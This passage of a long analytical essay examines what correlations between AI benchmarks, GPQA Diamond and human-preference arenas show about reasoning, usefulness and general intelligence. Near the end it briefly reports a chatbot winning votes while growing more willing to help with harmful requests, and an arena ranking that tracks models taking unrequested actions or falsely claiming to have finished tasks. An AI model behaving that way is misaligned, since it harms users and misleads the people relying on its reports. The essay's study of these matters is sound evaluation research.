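With a trend variance of 4 and a variance of 1 for everything else, *r* = 4/5 = 0.8. If the testers use only models released close together, the trend varies less. With a trend variance of 0.25, *r* falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, even though the skills and the tests are the same.

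A correlation of 0.8 is about as high as those Holliday and colleagues reported. Their models ranged from Llama 2 7B, which scored 55%, to Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly sixty times as large and scored 89.5%. They noted that scores rose roughly with size, so a shared trend with size could account for much of the correlation, although their results don't show how much.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about the correlations it publishes. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from other rankings. Results on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam likewise agreed for four models from 2024–25 but not for four models from 2026.

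Using models at a range of performance levels, as advised, makes the correlation steadier, but a wide range also lets the trend raise it. A narrow range removes most of the trend and leaves a small correlation that is hard to measure. To tell a correlation of 0.2 from zero at the usual 5% level, testers would need nearly a hundred models, all released at about the same time.

Newer models may do better on both tests because they reason better, but they may also know more, follow instructions better or have had more practice on exam questions. Any of these trends could produce the same correlation of 0.8. Better reasoning could well be the explanation for some pairs of benchmarks, but a defender of the argument needs other evidence to show it.

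Testers can run an experiment in which they change one thing about a model, such as whether it works through a problem before answering, and see whether its scores on both the benchmark and GPQA Diamond change. If only one score changes, the two tests differ in at least one way that the correlation did not show.

### An analogy game that agrees with GPQA Diamond

*The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) reports a result of this kind for GPQA Diamond. In the game, a language model writes a paragraph with blanks and several sets of words to fill them. Each set must turn the paragraph into a true description of a different subject. One paragraph by Claude Opus 4.5 begins with a navigator that moves through a space by sensing a local gradient. Depending on the words filled in, it describes a bacterium following a chemical, a climber on a slope, a professional looking for a better job or an ant on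 a pheromone trail.

The models then grade one another's work for factual accuracy, beauty, intelligence and a few other qualities. A model's total also depends on how well it grades. No person rates anything, and there is no answer key.

Twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI played with their reasoning modes switched off, and their total scores had a correlation of 0.98 with their GPQA Diamond scores. The 95% confidence interval would be about 0.93 to 0.99 if the models were independent samples from a larger population, but several were neighbouring versions from one family. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for so high a correlation.

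The game and GPQA Diamond ranked models in almost the same order, yet Nordfors describes the game as needing no reasoning. Switching on a model's reasoning mode hardly changes its rating in the game but raises its GPQA score, because GPQA questions call for derivations. A strong correlation with GPQA is therefore not enough to show that a test measures reasoning.

Nordfors suggests that both tests draw on the same store of knowledge, which models hold as patterns that apply across many subjects. The correlation fits this idea, but it would fit a general improvement from one model to the next just as well. "No reasoning" here means only that the model doesn't write out steps before it answers, and many psychologists would count making an analogy as reasoning. On that broader view, the game might measure one kind of reasoning and GPQA Diamond two, a difference that a correlation of 0.98 would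 not show.

### What the reference itself measures

Success on GPQA Diamond may reflect specialist knowledge as much as reasoning. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on dangerous capabilities, uses the benchmark to test reasoning but describes each question as requiring both reasoning and specialist knowledge.

If GPQA Diamond requires both reasoning and scientific knowledge, a new benchmark could correlate with it by testing either or both. Even a quiz on the boiling points of solvents, which mainly tests recall, might correlate well. The correlation alone doesn't show which of these abilities the new benchmark tests.

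One way to separate reasoning from knowledge is to keep the required knowledge easy. *General365* (2026) limits the knowledge its questions need to what schools teach up to about age 18, so a failure is more likely to come from poor reasoning than from ignorance. If a new benchmark correlated more strongly with a test like this than with a test of hard scientific facts, across the same models, that would be better evidence that it measures reasoning than a high correlation with GPQA Diamond alone.

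### Chains of correlations

People sometimes infer that if a new benchmark correlates with GPQA Diamond, and GPQA Diamond correlates with a third measure, the new benchmark must also correlate with that measure. How far this inference holds depends on how strong the first two correlations are.

Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the scores of one set of models on the new benchmark, GPQA Diamond and the third measure, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Split *x* and *z* into a part that *y* predicts and a remainder:

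*x* = *r*ₓᵧ*y* + *e*ₓ and *z* = *r*ᵧ₂*y* + *e*₂

In these formulas the subscript 2 stands for the third measure, so *r*ᵧ₂ is the correlation between *y* and *z*, and *r*ₓ₂ is the one between *x* and *z*. The remainders are uncorrelated with *y*, and their variances are 1 − *r*ₓᵧ² and 1 − *r*ᵧ₂². Multiplying the two equations and averaging over the models gives

*r*ₓ₂ = *r*ₓᵧ*r*ᵧ₂ + Cov(*e*ₓ, *e*₂)

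A covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. The lowest possible value is therefore

*r*ₓ₂ ≥ *r*ₓᵧ*r*ᵧ₂ − √((1 − *r*ₓᵧ²)(1 − *r*ᵧ₂²))

If both known correlations are 0.7, the lower bound is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the new benchmark may not correlate at all with the third measure. If both are 0.9, the lower bound is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62.

| Correlation of the new benchmark with GPQA Diamond | Correlation of GPQA Diamond with the third measure | Lowest possible correlation of the new benchmark with the third measure |
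|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

These are worst cases. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the third correlation is the product of the other two, or 0.49 for two correlations of 0.7. It can be higher if the new benchmark and the third measure share something that GPQA Diamond lacks. The same bound holds for Spearman's rank correlation, because it is an ordinary correlation between ranks.

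The bound holds only when all three correlations come from the same models. In practice, they often come from different studies with different models. If one researcher measured the first correlation among models from 2019 to 2025 and another measured the second among this year's leading models, the bound doesn't apply, even if both correlations are 0.9.

When the third measure is reasoning itself, a further problem is that nobody has figures for how well each model really reasons, so nobody can compute their correlation with GPQA Diamond. Any claim that GPQA Diamond scores track reasoning therefore needs an argument about construct validity.

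### When every benchmark agrees

A high correlation with GPQA Diamond is more informative if tests of other things correlate weakly with it, a contrast that discriminant validity requires.

Epoch AI computed Spearman correlations among 17 benchmarks from its collection, using only benchmarks where every pair had at least five models in common. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects.

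| Comparison | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.73 |
| Pairs in the same category | 0.79 |
| Pairs in different categories | 0.68 |
| Each benchmark with the Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.90 |

A later passage in Epoch AI's write-up swaps the figures for same and different categories and gives the number of benchmarks as 15. The swap is probably a mistake, because according to the opening summary, agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them, which fits only the order in the table. Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score, from many benchmarks, including these, so its high correlation with them is expected. Its correlation with individual benchmarks ranges from 0.46 to 0.96.

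These figures are a better baseline than zero for judging a new benchmark's correlation with GPQA Diamond. A correlation of 0.7 is about what Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. The new benchmark's makers would need a clearly higher figure to show that it has something special in common with GPQA Diamond. This would be hard to show, because the two medians differ by only 0.11 and some of the correlations were calculated from as few as five models.

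Epoch AI adds that its results are not a random sample. Testers choose which models to run on each benchmark, so a model with a score on one may have none on another. Wide gaps between models' release dates also raise the correlations, which are probably lower among current models than the table suggests.

Benchmark scores also correlate strongly outside Epoch AI's collection. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* compares 32 models on 89 benchmarks and describes the correlations between benchmark scores as "uniformly high", even though the benchmarks' questions overlapped only moderately in meaning.

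*POLAR-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents protect private information and how useful they are while doing so. The privacy scores correlated strongly with GPQA Diamond scores, even when the researchers removed any single model or family of models. The usefulness scores showed no significant positive correlation with GPQA Diamond. Stronger models were probably better at following the privacy rules, which would explain the privacy result. Inferring what a test measures from its correlation with GPQA Diamond would instead lead to the implausible conclusion that protecting private information tests scientific reasoning but being useful to the user does not.

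### Reasoning and knowledge in 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct study of this question. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. It excluded four benchmarks because the best models scored about the same as middling ones, and four more because models lost marks for the form of their answers. The set included MMLU, GSM8K and a collection of law-school admission puzzles, but not GPQA Diamond.

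If the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" pick out different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with a knowledge benchmark. Desai and colleagues found no such difference among capability benchmarks, leaving out summarisation tests, which did form a distinct group. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label exceeded the average between those with different labels by 0.00. The difference was −0.01 among models released before October 2024 and 0.00 among later ones, so old, weak models don't explain the result.

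They also looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave every AI system a single ability for both tests, and another that gave it a separate ability for each. They then checked which model better predicted held-out answers. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the predictions rank a correct answer above an incorrect one.

Modelling separate abilities raised AUC by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. Distinguishing between two reasoning tests therefore helped slightly more than distinguishing reasoning from knowledge. The method can detect a difference where one exists, because the gain was 0.062 for pairs of one test of whether models refuse harmful requests and one of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one of these tests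 tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42.

This is strong evidence that agreement alone doesn't show a benchmark measures reasoning, since a knowledge test would have agreed just as well. It is weaker evidence that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in language models. The 53 models included one with half a billion parameters and one with 685 billion, and such a wide range of sizes could hide smaller differences between the two abilities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the influence of general ability before comparing the benchmarks.

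The test setup may also have blurred the distinction between reasoning and knowledge. Models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, initially within five tokens, and give only the final answer to a set of competition mathematics problems. Models without a built-in reasoning mode had little chance to work anything out, so the scores may have depended less on reasoning than they usually do. Nobody knows whether reasoning and knowledge would separate better if every model could write out its steps.

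Agreement between benchmarks also depended on answer format. Desai and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared answer format each contributed to agreement among benchmarks of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal. When they distinguished multiple-choice questions, short answers that must match a key, and longer replies graded by another language model, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between replies graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell slightly below zero.

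Every benchmark graded by a language model in this comparison was a refusal test, and only one refusal test used another format, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the grading on these coefficients from the effect of the subject. That one test was multiple-choice, and it grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests. Multiple-choice and short-answer tests were harder to tell apart. A new multiple-choice benchmark may therefore gain only a little agreement with GPQA Diamond from its format, but a low correlation between the new benchmark and one graded by a language model could come from the grading.

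The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias, but models' accuracy on it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias, by 0.15 on average. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model could choose John because of a stereotype or because it reads carelessly, and you can't tell which from the score. The correlations gave Desai and colleagues a reason to look at the questions, which they had to do to explain the pattern.

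### Agreement on benchmarks and success on other tasks

The last step of the argument, that a measure of reasoning matters in practice, needs evidence that scores predict an outcome outside the test, which is called criterion validity. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) looked for such evidence in 23 open-weight models released from 2022 to 2024. They compared the models' results on four popular common-sense benchmarks with their results on eight other tasks that should also need common sense. The benchmarks include questions about which event would plausibly come next or how to use an everyday object. The other tasks include recognising sarcasm, spotting an indirect request and working out what someone falsely believes.

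The four benchmarks correlated strongly with one another, at about 0.92 on average, but their average correlations with the eight tasks were only 0.28 to 0.38. A model's rank among the 23 changed by about six places between a benchmark and a task, compared with an average of 7.7 places if the models were shuffled at random. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had one model in common or none.

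The averages don't show how widely the correlations varied between tasks. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, correlated at 0.88 with the false-belief task, but several benchmarks correlated negatively with a task about what speakers imply. Someone who tried only the false-belief task would have concluded that these benchmarks are excellent predictors.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether the commonsense scores carried information beyond a model's general ability. They controlled for scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection of MMLU questions and a grammar test, and for each model's size and family. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained significant. However, with only 23 models and so many adjustments, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

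Another analysis by Gevers and Daelemans was more favourable to the commonsense benchmarks. They left out one model family at a time and predicted its results from the other five. On the false-belief task, predictions based only on model size and the combined control scores were worse than guessing the average every time. With commonsense scores added, the predictions explained 48% of the variation. On a task about physical events, adding these scores raised the share explained from about 4% to 45%. The commonsense benchmarks therefore contained useful information about these two tasks that the controls, including GPQA Diamond, did not.

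This result may not hold for today's models. Many of the 23 models were small, and GPQA Diamond probably couldn't separate the weaker ones at all, since even GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing on it. The eight tasks were also short tests, with between 31 and about 200 questions each, so doing well on them is still quite different from doing well at real work. But if close agreement between benchmarks didn't carry over even to other short tests, there is little reason to assume it will carry over to real work.

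### Predicting one score from another

A high correlation is still useful. If two benchmarks have ranked past models similarly, a tester can use a new model's score on one to make a good guess at its score on the other, regardless of what either benchmark measures. Running a model on dozens of benchmarks is expensive, so these guesses can save a lot of money.

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, studied how to choose a few benchmarks that predict the rest. The data included results for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Among models not used to choose the subjects, five well-chosen subjects explained about 92% of the variation in the other subjects' scores. A single subject explained 86%, and five picked at random explained 89%.

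One of the methods Smola tested chose the same five subjects every time. Of those five, professional psychology was the best single predictor of scores in 27 of the remaining 52. The psychology score is useful for predicting those 27 scores even though the other subjects don't test psychology.

Prediction worked much less well when the table of past results had many gaps. In a collection of 118 models and 114 benchmarks, with about 31% of the scores filled in, the best choice of five benchmarks explained about 61% of the variation. In another, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, none of the methods for choosing benchmarks did significantly better than picking them at random. Based on the estimated correlations, one method should have explained 76% of the variation there, but its predictions were worse than guessing the average. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the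 correlations well.

Predictions were usually less accurate for a family of models that Smola had left out. Benchmarks chosen without regard to a group of tests predicted results on that group no better than randomly chosen benchmarks did. To predict results on a new type of task, a tester therefore has to collect some results on it first. Smola also warns that if everyone relied on a small set of benchmarks, developers might overfit to it and the old correlations could stop holding.

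Smola points out that a new benchmark adds information when existing benchmarks predict its results poorly. A benchmark that correlates with GPQA Diamond at 0.98 adds little information about the tested models beyond what GPQA Diamond provides, so it needs some other advantage. Nordfors' game has a plausible one, since the models write their own material during the test and can't have seen it in training. The game could continue to rank models after GPQA Diamond has become too easy, though nobody could then use GPQA Diamond to check the ranking.

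## What agreement with human-preference arenas shows about usefulness

Benchmark makers can also compare their ranking of models with the ranking from a human-preference arena, where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better reply. If the rankings are similar, the makers can argue that their benchmark measures something people want, which sounds closer to usefulness than agreement with another benchmark does.

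### How an arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders first called it Chatbot Arena, then renamed it LMArena, and now call it Arena. As the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)* explains, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the user learns their names only after voting. By 2025, users had cast more than 3 million votes on over 400 public models, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*.

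Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once. If model A's rating is *D* points higher than model B's, the predicted chance that A wins a vote between them is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so *P* is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes, and a 400-point lead means 91%, with ties counted as half a win.

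Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. Adding 200 points to every model's rating would not change the predicted result of any contest, so a rating can't show whether a model's replies are good. *Project MPG* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a contest between two bad replies may have the same effect on the ranking as a contest between two good ones.

### The argument from votes to usefulness

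The argument for a benchmark runs as follows:

1. The benchmark ranks models much as the arena does.
2. Arena votes reflect what people want.
3. So the benchmark tracks practical usefulness.

Spangher and colleagues use a cautious version of it. They combined several tests, mostly multiple-choice, into one score, and conceded that people rarely use language models to answer multiple-choice questions. They thought the score's strong correlation with Chatbot Arena mitigated this problem, but they still had some doubt about other uses. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test for AI agents that research questions on the web, reports a rank correlation of 0.94 with votes on a search arena and concludes that its scores are an effective proxy for human preference. Two rankings of six models have this correlation when they differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair.

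Researchers don't agree on what the arena measures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, take its ratings as a trustworthy sign of both human preferences and general capability. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) takes them as a sign of how well models follow instructions. Votes probably depend on all three to some extent, so a benchmark's correlation with the ratings doesn't show which of them the benchmark also measures.

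The argument's weakest step is from the second line to the third, because people can want a reply that turns out not to help them.

### What a vote records

A vote records which of two replies someone liked better soon after getting them. Suppose a user asks about a tax deduction. One model explains confidently and in detail how to claim it under a lapsed rule, and the other correctly says the deduction no longer exists. The user may well vote for the first, and that vote won't change if the tax office later rejects the claim.

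Votes are better evidence when the voter can check the reply on the spot, as with a joke, a translation into their own language or a short program they can run.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed picture of how people vote. The researchers had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into a chatbot, then set up their own arena, modelled on Chatbot Arena, at a conference and online. They threw out votes from people who hadn't had time to read both replies, along with other noisy votes, which left 1,291 of 1,685. The remaining voters seem to have paid attention, since they passed 100 of 102 checks in which the researchers planted an off-topic reply. But an off-topic reply is much easier to notice than a factual error.

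Voters also choose the questions. In this arena they most often asked for analysis, explanations, facts, advice and mathematics, and only 86 of the accepted contests included a follow-up question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters and that its users leaned towards software developers. One collection of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A law firm that wants a model to compare hundred-page contracts can't learn much from votes like these.

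*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the replies, rather than performance in sustained and consequential work. The point about sustained work is fair, because most of the conversations are short. The claim about persuasiveness needs evidence that voters respond to something other than the quality of the reply, and the study the paper cites, by Singh and colleagues, is mostly about how developers and operators treat the leaderboard.

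### Length, formatting and flattery

The effect of length is better evidence. In Huang and colleagues' arena, voters picked a winner between replies of different lengths 999 times, and they chose the longer reply 72% of the time. They chose it 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. They also favoured replies with lists and bold text.

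Arena corrects for this with what it calls style control, which has been the default on its leaderboard since May 2025. The correction adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = (ln 10) × *D*/400 + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄

The *z* terms are the differences between the two replies in length and in the number of list items, headers and bold passages. The *γ* coefficients and the ratings are estimated together from the votes. If the longer reply tends to win regardless of which model wrote it, the coefficient for length is positive, and a model gets less credit for winning with a longer reply.

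Correcting for style can change a ranking. Huang and colleagues compared the agents' chatbots with one that Nvidia had made from the same base model. Without style control, Nvidia's chatbot had a rating of 1,182 and the best of the agents' chatbots, trained by GPT-6 Astra, had 1,161. With style control, they were level at 1,094 and 1,095. The gap between the best and worst of the agents' chatbots also shrank, from 365 points to 208.

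It's hard to say whether correcting for length makes the ratings more accurate, because a longer reply may be padded or may answer the question more fully. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last, and more than a fifth of its replies were under 150 characters, which is often too short to be much help. The agents later received the votes on their own chatbots and had three more days to train them. The DeepSeek-trained chatbot's median reply grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its gap to Nvidia's chatbot fell from 207 points to 35, even after the correction for length. Either its longer replies were also better, or the correction missed part of the effect of length. Length can't explain every gain, since another chatbot gained 98 points while its replies stayed about the same length.

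Style control covers only features a program can count, so it would not remove an advantage from flattery. There is less evidence that flattery wins votes than one might expect. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use what they remember about a user, six annotators compared eight models. They tended to rate the less sycophantic models higher, with a correlation of −0.88. But the comparison was meant to check an automated measure of sycophancy and a related fault, and annotators in such a study may object to flattery that would please an ordinary user. The less sycophantic models may also have been better in other ways.

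### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the operators' reply

Developers have an incentive to train models to win arena votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena that differed from the one it released. LMArena changed its rules and said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

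Singh and colleagues published a much broader criticism that month, based on about 2 million contests and 243 models. Several of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and they disclose this.

Singh and colleagues' first complaint was about private testing. Developers could enter unreleased versions of a model under code names, look at the ratings and publish only the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

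Picking the best of several versions inflates the published rating even if the versions are equally good, because each rating contains some error and the developer picks the luckiest. The Cohere team entered two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference was within the margin of error. That's true, but a developer who can keep the higher rating benefits from that error. The margin was about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11. With independent errors of that size, the best of 27 identical versions would on average be overrated by a little over 20 points.

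The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena replied that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. It put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.6%, and a 50-point lead to 57%.

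LMArena also argued that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. New votes do remove the gains that came from luck. But the version that remains is the best at winning votes, and LMArena took for granted that it is also the most useful.

The second complaint was about who received the arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. LMArena accused them of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding these to the open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

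This data could help a developer prepare for the arena, because some prompts recur. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere received from the arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena. A language model judged the answers.

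| Share of arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena pointed out that no person voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show a gain on the arena itself. Singh and colleagues had relied on an earlier finding that ArenaHard agrees almost perfectly with the arena. But *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) later found that rankings by a language-model judge agreed with the arena's at an average Kendall's τ of only 0.48, which means they put about 74% of model pairs in the same order. Singh and colleagues read the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to the arena, but the training may simply have made the model better at conversation, which MMLU doesn't measure.

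Arena has since adopted some of its critics' proposals. In its April 2026 policy, it promises a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in contests, when only 47 were officially retired. If a developer tests a model privately and then releases it, Arena now marks the rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also reweights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the ratings, although those models' developers still get more data.

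Singh and colleagues had also asked for a limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and for a ban on withholding those versions' scores. Arena has adopted neither. Developers may still test several versions, as capacity allows, and get the results privately.

Arena is also a large business, which raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It sells detailed evaluations to some of the developers it ranks, so it has a reason to please them. But it also has a reason to protect the ranking's reputation, since few would pay for evaluations from a source they didn't trust.

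### How closely arenas and reasoning tests agree

Published correlations between arenas and reasoning tests range from strong to slightly negative. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena and found correlations of 0.37 for GPQA and 0.56 for MMLU, well below the 0.86 for ArenaHard. Their table is for nine models, but the exact GPQA and MMLU values are impossible with nine models and no ties. There may have been ties, or some models may have lacked scores, in which case the rows don't cover the same models. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level.

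In the same year, Spangher and colleagues found a much higher correlation between MMLU and the arena, 0.85 across about a dozen models. Their combined score correlated with the arena more strongly than MMLU did on raw scores (0.92 against 0.77), but less strongly on ranks (0.69 against 0.85). The claim that it improves on MMLU therefore holds only for raw scores.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared the arena with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles that many researchers treat as an intelligence test. They report a "limited correlation" and conclude that such tests fail to predict which models people prefer. They show the comparison only in plots and give no coefficient, so readers can't tell how limited the correlation was or whether chance could explain it.

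Huang and colleagues provide the most informative recent figures because the agents trained all ten of their chatbots from the same base model in the same week. Differences in the models' age and size therefore can't explain the correlations.

| Study | Test | Models | Rank correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPQA | 9 | 0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues | MMLU | 9 | 0.56 |
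| Spangher and colleagues | MMLU | about 12 | 0.85 |
| *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* | Syllogisms | 12 | 0.83 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPQA Diamond | 10 | 0.77 |
| Huang and colleagues | AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 10 | 0.10 |
| Huang and colleagues | HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 10 | −0.30 |
| Huang and colleagues | WildBench (chat replies, with a model as judge) | 10 | 0.95 |

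With ten models, the two results for competition mathematics are compatible with no relationship or with a moderate one in either direction. Smaller studies are even less informative. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) reports that, across five models, its new benchmark has a Kendall's τ of 0.60 with LMArena and 0.40 with GPQA Diamond. Five models make ten pairs, so the benchmark ranked eight pairs in the same order as LMArena and seven in the same order as GPQA Diamond. The paper presents these values as descriptive rather than significant.

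### Why neither result settles the matter

A benchmark and an arena can rank the same chatbots differently and both be accurate. Of the ten chatbots, the one trained by Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest AIME score (66.7%, against 21.7% for Nvidia's chatbot with its reasoning mode off), but voters ranked it eighth. It had learned to reason at great length, and in 8.6% of its replies the reasoning used up all the available space, so the arena had to prompt it for an answer. Someone with a hard mathematics problem might still sensibly choose it, even though it was often unpleasant to talk to.

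Dhar and colleagues count disagreement with the arena against the benchmark, which assumes that votes are the proper standard. Other researchers count it in the benchmark's favour. *LivingArena* (2026), which tests how well models find one another's weaknesses, has a correlation of only 0.41 with Chatbot Arena, and its makers say this is expected because their benchmark rewards different behaviour. They may well be right, but if researchers treat high agreement as proof that a benchmark is valid and low agreement as proof that it is original, no result can count against it. Benchmark makers could avoid this by saying in advance which result they expect and why.

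Agreement is no easier to interpret, because in most studies it may come from newer models doing better at everything. Huang and colleagues largely ruled that out and still found a correlation of 0.77 between GPQA Diamond scores and the votes, but something other than reasoning could explain it. Two of their chatbots scored 2.3% and 10.3% on GPQA Diamond, far below chance, mostly because they didn't finish their answers or didn't give them in the required form. Voters also ranked both near the bottom. A chatbot that has trouble completing an answer will do badly on both measures, however well it reasons. Another likely explanation for WildBench's correlation of 0.95 is that the language model judging the chat replies may favor long, detailed ones, as people do.

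The second round of training gives another reason for caution. After the agents had trained on the votes, eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to Nvidia's in the style-controlled ratings, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. The chatbots that gained more with voters did not tend to gain more on the benchmarks (the correlation was −0.19). One chatbot gained 68 points with voters while becoming much more willing to help with harmful requests, since voters who get the help they asked for have no reason to mark it down.

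A benchmark score that correlates with votes doesn't necessarily correlate with usefulness, even if votes do. The same is true of correlations linked through GPQA Diamond: two measures that each correlate with it may not correlate with each other. To measure the link between votes and usefulness, researchers would have to find out what people did with the replies.

### The case for arenas

Arenas avoid several problems of fixed tests. Users keep writing new prompts, so a developer can't simply memorise an answer key, although some prompts recur. Users also make requests that have no single right answer, and they write in many languages. By January 2025, 43.5% of Chatbot Arena's prompts were in languages other than English, up from 23.9% in April 2023.

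Voters can also catch faults that benchmarks miss. On Huang and colleagues' capability benchmarks, the chatbots trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each closed about 41% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's chatbot. But voters rated the Gemini-trained one 94 points higher, even after style control. The DeepSeek-trained chatbot tended to give very short replies, which barely lowered its benchmark scores, but people who wanted an explanation noticed the lack of detail.

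For some purposes, preference is the goal. If a company wants a chatbot whose explanations its customers like, the customers' votes are direct evidence of whether it has succeeded. A benchmark that agrees with an arena is then useful because it can help predict the votes without waiting for them. This was part of Zhao and colleagues' aim, because new models take a long time to collect enough votes for a reliable rating.

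Arena has also begun to assess more than which reply people prefer. IT之家 reports that Arena has added a ranking for alignment, which covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely says it has finished a task. Users can also have models write whole programs, then run them and at least see which ones work.

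## Whether high scores on many benchmarks show general intelligence

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that Google announced Gemini 3 with a table showing the model ahead on nineteen benchmarks. Such a table could be evidence of general intelligence, since a quirk of one test could hardly explain nineteen high scores. How strong that evidence is depends on what general intelligence means and on why a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others.

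### Four definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they made this a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all computable environments *μ*

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the expected total reward for agent *π* in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

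Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is hard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the formula's reliance on Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.

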